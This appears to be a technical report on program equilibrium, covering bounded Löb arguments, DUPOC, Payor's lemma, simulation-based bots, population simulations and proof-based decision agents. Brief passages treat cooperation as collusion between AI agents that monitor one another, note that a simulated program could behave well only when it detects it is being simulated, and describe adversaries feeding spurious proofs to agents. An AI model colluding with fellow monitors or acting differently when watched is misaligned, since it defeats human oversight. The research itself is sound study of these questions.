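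A larger budget for the DefectBot test might also work. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) states that, for a wide class of systems with finitely many axioms, a program can write out proofs of Con(n) in polynomial time, and even a weak system of arithmetic can prove that the program works for every n. This suggests that a PrudentBot that searches in such a system could use a budget of k for the cooperation test and a fixed power of k for the DefectBot test. It could still fail to recognise a DUPOC with a much larger budget, because the certificate for that DUPOC's failed search might not fit within PrudentBot's budget.

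### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that when DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k) for large k, DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates (D, C), but they couldn't prove it.

This match also seems to turn on certificates. CUPOD cooperates only if its search fails, so to cooperate DUPOC needs a proof that CUPOD's search fails. In the same way, to defect CUPOD needs a proof that DUPOC's search fails. We can list what happens in each case:

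| DUPOC's search | CUPOD's search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | (D, C) |
| Succeeds | Fails | (C, C) |
| Fails | Succeeds | (D, D) |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | (C, D) |

The last row is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable. If we could also show that the searches succeed or fail together, only (D, C) would be left. The obvious argument for this is that CUPOD is DUPOC with C and D exchanged, so whatever happens to one search should happen to the other.

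Critch and colleagues rejected this argument because C and D are not exchanged inside the proof checker that both programs use. In PA, for example, we might represent C by 0 and D by 1. PA's axioms treat 0 and 1 differently, so exchanging them makes many correct proofs invalid. Even if every proof about C had a counterpart about D, the counterpart might be a few symbols longer. One program's search could then find a proof of exactly k symbols while the other's failed.

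Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by choosing a symmetric proof system. They add two constants to the language of PA, one for each move, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They also include the same axiom with the constants exchanged, so a proof never needs an extra step to convert one version into the other.

Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof in this system gives a correct proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same number of symbols. PA's axioms don't mention the constants, so they stay the same. The new axiom becomes its other version, which is also an axiom, and the rules of logic apply equally to both constants.

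A sentence about DUPOC has to refer to DUPOC's code number. If it used an ordinary numeral, swapping the two constants that stand for the moves wouldn't change the numeral, so the sentence would still be about DUPOC when it should be about CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to a program by an expression that calculates its number from the two constants. Swapping the constants in the expression for DUPOC(k) then gives the expression for CUPOD(k).

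The rest of the proof is short:

1. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)".
2. Exchanging the moves turns this statement into "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", which is the statement CUPOD(k) tries to prove.
3. Exchanging the moves in a proof doesn't change its length, so either both programs find a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.
4. If both did, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC is unexploitable.
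5. So neither finds a proof, and both make their default moves. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

This holds for every k, with no unknown threshold. Each program searches for a proof of a true statement, since CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects. As with AntiBot, neither statement has a proof short enough to find. The argument doesn't estimate the length of any proof, so it doesn't depend on solving the bounded consistency problem. The result agrees with the method of levels for unlimited searches. At level 0, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. From level 1 on, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

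The argument shows more generally that a program and its mirror image always make opposite moves against each other. For example, CIMCIC's mirror image is DIMDID(k), which defects if it can prove that its own defection implies its opponent's. CIMCIC is unexploitable, so it defects and DIMDID(k) cooperates.

Critch and colleagues posed the problem for any extension of PA that meets certain efficiency conditions, but this solution depends on the symmetry of one particular system. In a system that fixes C as 0 and D as 1, a proof and its counterpart may differ in length, so line 3 no longer follows. We would then need another way to exclude (C, C) and (D, D). Either outcome would require a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program's search fails, and such a proof would again yield a proof of Con(n) in about n symbols. If no proof of Con(n) is that short, the outcome is (D, C) in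 those systems too.

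## Other routes to cooperation, and tests on populations of programs

Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, whose proof depends on the self-referential sentence Ψ. If the programs search for a proof of a slightly different statement, they can cooperate without using the theorem or Ψ. Other programs run their opponent's code instead of searching for proofs.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a relative of Löb's theorem with a much shorter proof. For every sentence P,

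if ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, then ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem needs only a proof of □P → P. Payor's lemma has a stronger hypothesis, that P follows whenever □P → P is provable. Its proof takes six lines.

1. ⊢ P → (□P → P), by elementary logic.
2. ⊢ □P → □(□P → P), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, by hypothesis.
4. ⊢ □P → P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□P → P), from line 4 by condition 1.
6. ⊢ P, from lines 3 and 5.

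Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could apply the theorem there. Lines 5 and 6 instead reach the same conclusion by using Payor's hypothesis a second time, so the proof doesn't need the diagonal lemma or the third derivability condition.

FairBot's code gives P ↔ □P, which doesn't supply Payor's hypothesis, so using the lemma requires programs with a different rule. Critch applied it to such programs in a 2023 post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. We can call the two-player version PayorBot.

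```
PayorBot(X):
    let P be "PayorBot and X cooperate with each other"
    if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

When two PayorBots play each other, each cooperates exactly when □(□P → P) is true, so ⊢ P ↔ □(□P → P) follows from their code. By Payor's lemma, PA proves P, so both cooperate. The same argument works for any number of players if P is the statement that all of them cooperate.

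PayorBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with PayorBot, which is FairBot's rule. Let a be the statement that PayorBot cooperates with X, and let b be the statement that X cooperates with PayorBot, so that P is "a and b". If PayorBot cooperates, PA proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and therefore b. Conversely, suppose PA proves b. By the internal form of Löb's theorem, a is then equivalent in PA to □a, so PA proves a, and PayorBot cooperates.

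FairBot needs Löb's theorem to cooperate with its copy, but only the soundness of PA to be unexploitable. PayorBot cooperates with its copy without the theorem, but still needs it to avoid being exploited. Against DefectBot, for example, P is false and PA can prove this, so □P → P amounts to the consistency of PA. If PA could prove its own consistency, PayorBot would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0.

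### Payor's lemma with a length limit

Let PayorBot(k) search for a proof of at most k symbols that □ₖ⸝₂P → P, where □ₖ⸝₂ again limits the inner proof to k/2 symbols. Two copies cooperate for all large k:

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Adding a multiple of log₂ k symbols turns it into a proof of □ₖ⸝₂P → P. For large k this has at most k symbols, so both searches succeed and P is true.
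2. PA can carry out this reasoning for all large k at once, so it has a single general proof of □ₖ⸝₂P → P.
3. Filling in a particular k makes the general proof at most about twice as long, plus log₂ k symbols. For large k the result fits in k symbols. It is the proof that both programs are looking for, so they cooperate.

Unlike the bounded version of Löb's theorem, this argument does not require an estimate of how many symbols PA needs to check a proof inside PA. That estimate was the largest part of the Lean formalization by Duclaux and colleagues.

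The disadvantage appears when PayorBot(k) plays DefectBot. P is false, so PayorBot(k) is in effect searching for a proof that P has no proof of at most k/2 symbols. That statement is true, and if it has a proof of at most k symbols, PayorBot(k) finds the proof and cooperates. Such a proof would yield a proof of Con(n) for some n close to k/2, so PayorBot's safety depends on a version of the bounded consistency problem. If we replaced k/2 with a small enough root of k, Pudlák's polynomial upper bound would guarantee a proof of at most k symbols, and DefectBot would exploit PayorBot for all large k. DUPOC(k) is unexploitable whatever the answer to the bounded consistency problem.

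A similar attempt to remove DefectBot from PrudentBot's definition fails, as the levels used for modal agents show. The new program would cooperate if it proved two statements, "if there is a proof that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if there is a proof that I defect, my opponent defects". If it uses PA for both tests, FairBot fails the second, because at level 0 every □ is true and FairBot cooperates. The program therefore defects against FairBot. If it uses PA+1 for the second test, level 0 no longer counts. But the program cooperates at level 0, so "there is a proof that I defect" is false at every later level, and every opponent passes the second test. The program then cooperates even with CooperateBot.

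### Acting on high probability instead of proof

Later posts on LessWrong have extended Payor's lemma to programs that, unlike PDUPOC, act without a complete proof once they are confident enough. Let LP mean "P has probability at least 0.9". The lemma becomes

if ⊢ L(LP → P) → P, then ⊢ P.

The six-line proof carries over because it uses only two rules: if ⊢ P, then ⊢ LP; and if ⊢ P → Q, then ⊢ LP → LQ. Both are reasonable for probabilities, since a provable sentence should have probability 1 and a consequence should be at least as probable as what implies it.

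Löb's proof doesn't carry over in the same way, because it uses condition 2 in full, and the corresponding principle for L is false. Suppose we draw a number from 1 to 10 at random. Let P be "the number is not 1" and Q be "the number is neither 1 nor 2". P has probability 0.9. "If P, then Q" fails only when the number is 2, so it also has probability 0.9. But Q has probability only 0.8. Each use of condition 2 can lower the probability in this way, but Payor's proof avoids this because its implications are certain.

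The probabilistic lemma still relies on the strong assumption that the system assigns probability 1 to every sentence it can prove, and can prove that its own probabilities follow the two rules. A real program with limited computing time would have to approximate this.

### A proof that refers to itself

Critch and colleagues had asked in 2022 for a different way to avoid Ψ. They conjectured that one could prove Löb's theorem by constructing a whole proof that refers to itself:

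1. This proof is a proof of P.
2. Therefore □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P.
4. Therefore P.

The difficulty is line 1, because each line of a proof in PA has to be an axiom or follow from earlier lines, and nothing comes before line 1. Critch and colleagues left open whether some proof of this kind exists. Payor's lemma doesn't settle the question, because its hypothesis is stronger than Löb's.

They wanted such a proof partly because people could use the same argument. They drafted a "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that have inspected each other's policies, culture and personnel. The affidavit states that it and the attached inspection records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate. Members of both can read it, so each institution can tell that the other will cooperate. Each institution's policies make it cooperate once it concludes this, so both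 cooperate.

The affidavit isn't a contract and adds no means of enforcement. According to Critch and colleagues, most of the work is in adopting DUPOC-like policies and producing adequate records, and the document then only triggers those policies. Its opening claim would be worthless without those policies and records, since anyone can write in a document that it proves something. Payor's lemma suggests a version with no self-reference. If each institution's policy were to cooperate once it had verified the conditional "if both of us could establish that we will both cooperate, we would both cooperate", the document would only have to establish that conditional from the records.

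### Running the opponent's code

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result never halts against its own copy. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a simple fix called ε-grounded Fair Bot, which sometimes cooperates without running its opponent.

```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(GroundedFairBot)
```

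When two copies play each other with ε = 0.1, the first runs the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain, so a chain has 10 runs on average, and about one in 38,000 has more than 100. The last run returns C and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate however long the chain is. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

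DefectBot gets 3 against this program with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, for an average of 1.2. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability p averages 1.2 + 0.8p, which reaches its maximum of 2 at p = 1. Two copies of the program are therefore a program equilibrium. This is true for any positive ε up to 1/2, above which DefectBot would average more than 2. The limit depends on the payoffs, and is 2/3 for those in Oesterheld's 2022 note.

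GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.1, it gets 0.9 on average against DefectBot, while DUPOC gets 1. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises its average to 0.99 but makes the average chain 100 runs long. Like FairBot, GroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

### More than two players

With three players, the program would have to run both of its opponents, each of which might run two more programs. For ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 more runs on average, and the probability that the process ends is 1/9. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats that count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position 0, it moves immediately. At any later position, it first runs all the programs at every earlier position by passing them the same sequence with some numbers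 removed from the front. It then responds to the resulting history of moves.

The positions can only decrease, so the process ends with probability 1. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the starting position, and the expected running time is infinite for small ε. Most of these runs are duplicates, so if the programs store their results, the expected time becomes finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the rules for responding to a history are fast.

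Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, in games with any number of players. Any achievable set of average payoffs is possible in equilibrium if each player gets strictly more than the most that player could guarantee against the others' efforts to keep their payoff low.

Without shared random numbers this is no longer true. In one of their examples, three pirates share 30 pieces of gold. They get 10 each if all cooperate, while a lone defector gets 14 and the others nothing. Two pirates can punish a defector by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one simulation. Each of the other pirates then sees it defect in every simulated round with probability 3/4, and otherwise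 in none, independently of what it really does. Both therefore hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate gets 10.75 on average. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66, so universal cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

The problem doesn't arise in games where every payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since a player gets 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. But Cooper and colleagues also show that simulation-based programs can't achieve Tennenholtz's full result without shared randomness.

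### Which method is cheaper and more robust

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof. Simulation is easy to implement, and it works against programs that are hard to interpret, such as large neural networks, even if it might be impossible to prove anything useful about them. It is also robust to differences in code, since it responds only to what the opponent does.

Critch and colleagues argue that proof can be more efficient than running the opponent, because a program can try a known proof before searching for one. This could save time if the opponent is slow to run. It would save little against a copy of GroundedFairBot, because ten short runs already take little time. Against DefectBot, one run is enough to reveal defection, while DUPOC has to complete its entire search.

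This comparison leaves out some drawbacks of simulation. A program that simulates DUPOC(k) has to carry out DUPOC's proof search, however long that takes. The simulated opponent must also be unable to detect the simulation, or it could cooperate there and defect in the real game. In the design by Cooper and colleagues, a program's random sequence doesn't reveal whether another program is running it, but a deployed system might detect this from other clues.

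### Do the two kinds of program cooperate with each other?

Oesterheld showed in 2022 that FairBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate with each other, for proof searches without a length limit. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates with GroundedFairBot, and let B be the statement that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot.

1. ⊢ □B → A, from FairBot's code.
2. ⊢ A → B, from GroundedFairBot's code. It either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
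3. ⊢ □B → B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ B, by Löb's theorem, so both programs cooperate.

The bounded version of Löb's theorem gives the same result for DUPOC(k) when k is large. GroundedFairBot doesn't need a proof because it finds out DUPOC's move by running DUPOC.

If CIMCIC replaces FairBot, the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem. The conditional that CIMCIC tries to prove is line 2 with CIMCIC in place of FairBot, and it follows in PA directly from GroundedFairBot's code.

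PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with GroundedFairBot. The original version cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. GroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot defects against it. For ε = 0.1, PrudentBot then gets 1.2 on average and GroundedFairBot gets 0.9. Oesterheld's modified version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with GroundedFairBot, which cooperates in return, if θ is at most 1 − ε.

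With that change, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and GroundedFairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium, as long as ε is small enough relative to the payoffs. Players therefore don't have to agree beforehand on which of these designs to use. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four.

### Eight programs in one population

Results about pairs of programs don't show which programs would become common if many kinds interacted. In 2022, Critch and colleagues asked when a population that contains DUPOCs will evolve until every program is G-fair, meaning that it cooperates with any opponent whose cooperation it can easily verify.

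Duclaux and colleagues studied a population of eight programs, all with the same large proof budget k. The population consists of CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four programs that test the opponent by running it.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Makes the move that the opponent makes against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Makes the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot |
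| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent |

In these experiments, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1. Players may choose a program at random with fixed probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues computed all the equilibria of this game, which form three separate groups. The table lists the mixtures at the corners of each group.

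| Outcome | Mixtures a player may use | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | DUPOC alone; 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DUPOC; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 DUPOC; 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DUPOC | 2 |
| Both cooperate with probability 11/18 | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1.5 |
| Both always defect | DefectBot alone; 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 0 |

Within a group, the two players can use different mixtures, so the table gives 16 + 1 + 4 = 21 corner equilibria. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players always choose it with probability at least 1/9 in these equilibria.

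The 1/9 comes from the conditions that keep other programs from gaining an advantage. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from TitForTatBot and DUPOC, so it has no advantage as long as CooperateBot's share is at most 2/3. OBot exploits TitForTatBot but gets 0 from DUPOC, so it has no advantage as long as TitForTatBot's share is at most twice DUPOC's. Together these limits leave at least 1/9 for DUPOC. This figure depends on the payoffs, and those used elsewhere in this report give at least 1/4.

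### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs. Every one ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all survived in 955 of the populations. Only TitForTatBot and DUPOC survived in 30, only CooperateBot and DUPOC in 7, and only DUPOC in 8. DUPOC's final share was never below 15%.

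The survivors all cooperate with one another and earn the same, so the model favours none of them. They differ in how well they resist newcomers. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can invade one of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight does better against DUPOC than DUPOC does. The model leaves out random drift. If chance pushed DUPOC's share low enough in a real population, exploiters could spread again.

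These results only partly answer the question Critch and colleagues posed. The populations became cooperative, but most of them kept TitForTatBot, which isn't G-fair. A short simulation is enough to prove that DBot cooperates with TitForTatBot, but TitForTatBot defects against DBot because DBot would defect against CooperateBot. So a population can settle on full cooperation even though some of its members would defect against a newcomer whose cooperation they could verify.

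### How much depends on the choice of programs

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other sets of programs. When they removed CUPOD, the three outcomes stayed the same and every population still reached full cooperation. Adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, which each defect only against the program in their name, reduced the share of cooperative populations to 97.5%. DupocTrollBot cooperates with DefectBot but defects against DUPOC, so DefectBot gets 3 against it and DUPOC gets 0. Where DUPOC became rare, it recovered very slowly or not at all within the simulated time. When they also added CIMCIC and its mirror image DIMDID, every population reached full cooperation again, because CIMCIC plays the same role as DUPOC and DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against it.

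Among the original eight programs, DUPOC's matches with DBot and EBot are undecided. The results so far assume that no certificate of a failed search fits within the budget, so DUPOC defects and exploits both opponents. If the certificates fit, DUPOC cooperates with both opponents and gets 2 instead of 3. There are then five groups of equilibria instead of three, and 959 of 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. The other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended. The fully cooperative equilibria are the same under either assumption.

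The tests still cover at most twelve programs, which the researchers selected. The researchers argue that a larger set isn't necessary, because adding programs that always do worse than some other program leaves the equilibria unchanged. This argument doesn't apply to added programs that do well. For example, none of the four sets includes PrudentBot. A version of PrudentBot that cooperates with DUPOC, such as one that uses PA+1 for its DefectBot test, would score 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against DUPOC. If it were added, a mixture of only CooperateBot and DUPOC would no longer be an equilibrium.

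### When programs know each other only partly

Real agents seldom see each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues repeated the experiment with programs that receive only the probability that the opponent is each of the eight programs. Each program applies its usual rule to every candidate and adds up the probabilities of the ones it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α, which the researchers call its caution.

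They measured transparency as the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Transparency is 0 if the information reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.5 means that 1.5 bits remain on average. In one series of tests, a program was most likely to confuse its opponent with programs that make similar moves, and in the other, with programs that have similar source code.

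In both series, full cooperation became possible suddenly as transparency rose. With similar moves as the source of confusion and α = 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which this happened.

| Caution α | Confusion between similar moves | Confusion between similar code |
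|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below these values the populations ended in defection, except at a few low levels of transparency in the first series, where they cycled among four programs and reached mutual cooperation only about 20% of the time.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a general result about games in which each player could always switch to a program that makes any desired move but looks the same to the opponent. Because the opponent cannot respond to the switch, the only equilibrium outcomes without randomization are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is mutual defection. Information about an opponent therefore supports cooperation only if it reveals something about what the opponent will do.

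With partial information, DUPOC can also be exploited. Its proofs are still correct, but they are about the candidates, and the actual opponent may be a different program. A lower α makes cooperation possible with less information but allows more exploitation.

The single thresholds in the table depend on the assumption that no certificate fits. If certificates do fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency. At higher levels of caution, though, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear in between. Duclaux and colleagues do not claim a single threshold in that case. Because mutual cooperation stands for collusion in their model, a threshold would indicate how much AI agents that monitor one another can safely learn about each other. They acknowledge a large gap between their small programs and language models.

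A threshold also appears in a model without proofs, in which each program is a single adjustable number. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), a player's probability of cooperating depends on its own number plus γ times the opponent's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number to raise its own payoff. Near the midpoint, where both cooperate half the time, a small increase in a player's number raises the opponent's probability of cooperating γ times as much as the player's own. With this report's payoffs, the player gains 2γ from the opponent's extra cooperation for every 1 it loses from its own, so learning moves towards cooperation when γ is above 1/2.

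## Agents that search for proofs about their own choices

DUPOC and PrudentBot follow rules their designers wrote for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A more general agent would work out the outcome of each option and choose the best. This is difficult when the agent is a program inside the world it reasons about. Its code already determines which option it will take, so to evaluate the others it has to work out what would happen if it did something it won't do.

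### Choosing by proof

Slepnev proposed a method in a LessWrong post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The world is a deterministic program, world(), which calls another deterministic program, agent(), and returns a payoff. The agent has the source code of both. In its general form, the method is:

```
agent():
    for each action a:
        search for a proof in PA of "agent() = a → world() = u",
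        for some payoff u
    return the action with the highest u found
```

Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalization. The idea behind it came from Vladimir Nesov, Yudkowsky, and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Newcomb's problem illustrates the method. An agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only that box, and is otherwise empty. In Slepnev's version, the predictor runs agent(). PA can then prove from the world's code that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes only the second. Neither proof depends on how the agent makes its decision.

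An agent using this method also cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both players run the same code, so PA proves Rapoport's premise that they must decide alike. PA therefore also proves that cooperating yields a payoff of 2 and defecting yields 1.

### The five-and-ten problem

Now suppose the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the money matters. According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which Slepnev posted in March 2012, Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out the difficulty that this choice illustrates. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use these two programs, in which x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

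```
world():
    if agent() = 10: return 10
    if agent() = 5: return 5

agent():
    search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "agent() = 5 → world() = x, and agent() = 10 → world() = y"
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

If the agent takes $5, then "agent() = 10 → world() = 0" is true simply because "agent() = 10" is false. So the agent may not take $10, even though it takes $5 only if it proves that $5 pays more.

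Let S be the sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 0", or in symbols, "agent() = 5 → world() = 5, and agent() = 10 → world() = 0".

1. ⊢ □S → agent() = 5, from the agent's code. In S, x is 5 and y is 0, so a proof of S makes the agent take 5.
2. ⊢ agent() = 5 → world() = 5, from the world's code.
3. ⊢ agent() = 5 → (agent() = 10 → world() = 0). The agent returns only one action, so if it returns 5, "agent() = 10" is false.
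4. ⊢ agent() = 5 → S, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □S → S, from lines 1 and 4.
6. ⊢ S, by Löb's theorem.

So a proof of S exists, and the agent finds it and takes $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, and S is true, but only because proving S leads the agent to take $5. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof lets two FairBots cooperate, but here it costs the agent $5.

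An agent that searches only proofs of up to k symbols also takes the $5 when k is large, by Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. When k is small, the agent finds no proof that $5 pays more and takes the $10 by default, so a longer search leads it to a worse choice.

### The order of the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent ignores proofs that $10 pays more. A fairer agent would look for any sentence of the form above and act on the first one it proves. Let T be the sentence that correctly describes the world, "agent() = 5 → world() = 5, and agent() = 10 → world() = 10". A proof of S makes this fairer agent take $5 only if it finds that proof before a proof of T.

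Line 1 of the argument therefore requires that PA can prove that if S has a proof, the search finds a proof favouring $5 before any proof favouring $10. This condition holds, for example, if the agent first checks whether S is provable and considers T only if it is not. It fails if the agent tries short proofs first, because T follows from the world's code in a few lines, and the agent then takes $10.

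Trying short proofs first doesn't always work, because spurious proofs can be short too. Suppose the payoff for taking $10 is the result of a long calculation. A direct proof of T has to follow that calculation, but a proof of S only has to show that the agent doesn't take $10, which may depend only on the agent's code. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if we replace a simple world with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the shortest proof can be a spurious one that skips the complicated part.

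A safer order starts from the best outcome. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, and for each one it checks every action to see whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff. It takes the first action for which PA does. Since PA is sound and the agent takes that action, it gets that payoff. Spurious proofs are then harmless, because they can only mislead about actions the agent doesn't take. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent gets $10. This method requires a list of the possible payoffs and some way to tell that a proof doesn't exist.

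### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev described a different repair in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). It adds one rule, which Nesov had formulated earlier that year, to the start of the original method:

1. If PA proves agent() ≠ a for some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves agent() = a → world() = u.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

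Slepnev called the new rule "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. The agent never has to carry out this seemingly self-destructive rule, because PA is sound. If PA proved agent() ≠ 10, the agent would take 10, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

With this rule, PA can't prove S. PA proves from the world's code that taking 10 pays 10. If it also proved S, it would prove that taking 10 pays 0. The world can't return both, so PA would prove that agent() ≠ 10, which we have just seen it never does. Step 2 therefore finds only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes $10. Line 1 of the Löb argument no longer holds, because a proof of S would trigger the new rule and make the agent take 10 instead of 5.

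The drawback is that the agent cannot predict its own choice. We can work out that it takes $10, but if PA could prove that, PA would also prove agent() ≠ 5, and the agent would take $5. Our argument relies on PA's soundness, which PA cannot prove.

Like FairBot, the repaired agent needs an oracle for provability, because step 1 looks for proofs that don't exist.

Benson-Tilsen (2014) asked whether a less peculiar rule would do. He studied simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, and concluded, in the abstract that appears in MIRI's *New report* (2014), that playing chicken is the only way for them to guarantee optimal behaviour. Löb's theorem explains why. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not take a". Suppose PA can prove from the agent's code that if N were provable, the agent would take something other than a. Then:

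1. ⊢ □N → N, from the code.
2. ⊢ N, by Löb's theorem.

So the agent never takes *a*. The argument doesn't depend on the payoff for *a*, so the agent would refuse *a* even if the payoff were very large. To avoid this, the agent must take *a* if it finds a proof that it won't.

The agent that starts from the best outcome does something similar without an explicit rule. If PA proved that the agent won't take *a*, PA would also prove that taking *a* leads to the highest possible payoff, since anything follows from a false premise. The agent would then take *a*, unless another action had already passed the same test.

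### Playing chicken with a limited search

Suppose the chicken rule checks proofs of up to k symbols, and the search for payoffs checks proofs of up to m symbols. Let g be the length of the shortest proof that taking 10 pays 10. If a spurious proof of at most m symbols showed that taking 10 pays 0, combining the two proofs would prove agent() ≠ 10 in about m + g symbols. If k is at least this large, the chicken rule would apply, and the earlier argument rules out the spurious proof. The agent also needs m to be at least g, or it won't find the correct payoff.

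But g depends on the world and can be very large if the payoff comes from a long calculation, so no choice of k and m works for every world. Slepnev raised this objection to an earlier model with limited proofs, whose limit he called "a magic constant" that no one could derive from the world's code. His model with an oracle has a clearer standard of success: if PA proves that one action is the best, the agent takes it.

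A limited agent also always halts, so PA can prove what it does by working through the computation. Like AntiBot, which cooperates if it proves that it defects, the agent rules out only *short* PA proofs of its action. A program with a larger budget can find longer proofs, including spurious ones, and might pass them on.

Slepnev's 2012 post describes an agent that receives proofs from outside, checks whether they are valid, and takes an action if given a valid proof that the action is best. A malicious proof searcher can give it a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the same point about any agent that obeys proofs about its own action. If a proof that the agent will take action *a* makes it take *a*, Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, whatever *a* is. An adversary could present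 the proof, or the agent could come across it by itself.

### A false conditional that isn't vacuous

S is misleading because its second half has a false premise. To recognise such conditionals, a reader in the discussion of Slepnev's oracle model suggested calling "if P, then Q" spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false or that Q is true. Someone replied that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer could defeat this test.

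*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a harder case, directed at a conjecture of Garrabrant's. The agent and its world are:

```
world():
    if agent() = 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    else:
        return 5

agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 → world() = 10":
        return 1
    else:
        return 2
```

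PA is consistent, so action 1 would seem to pay 10. But the agent takes action 2 and gets 5:

1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. PA can verify this from the code.
2. So "agent() = 1 → world() = 10" implies, in PA, that PA is consistent.
3. PA doesn't prove its own consistency, so it doesn't prove that conditional either. The agent takes action 2.

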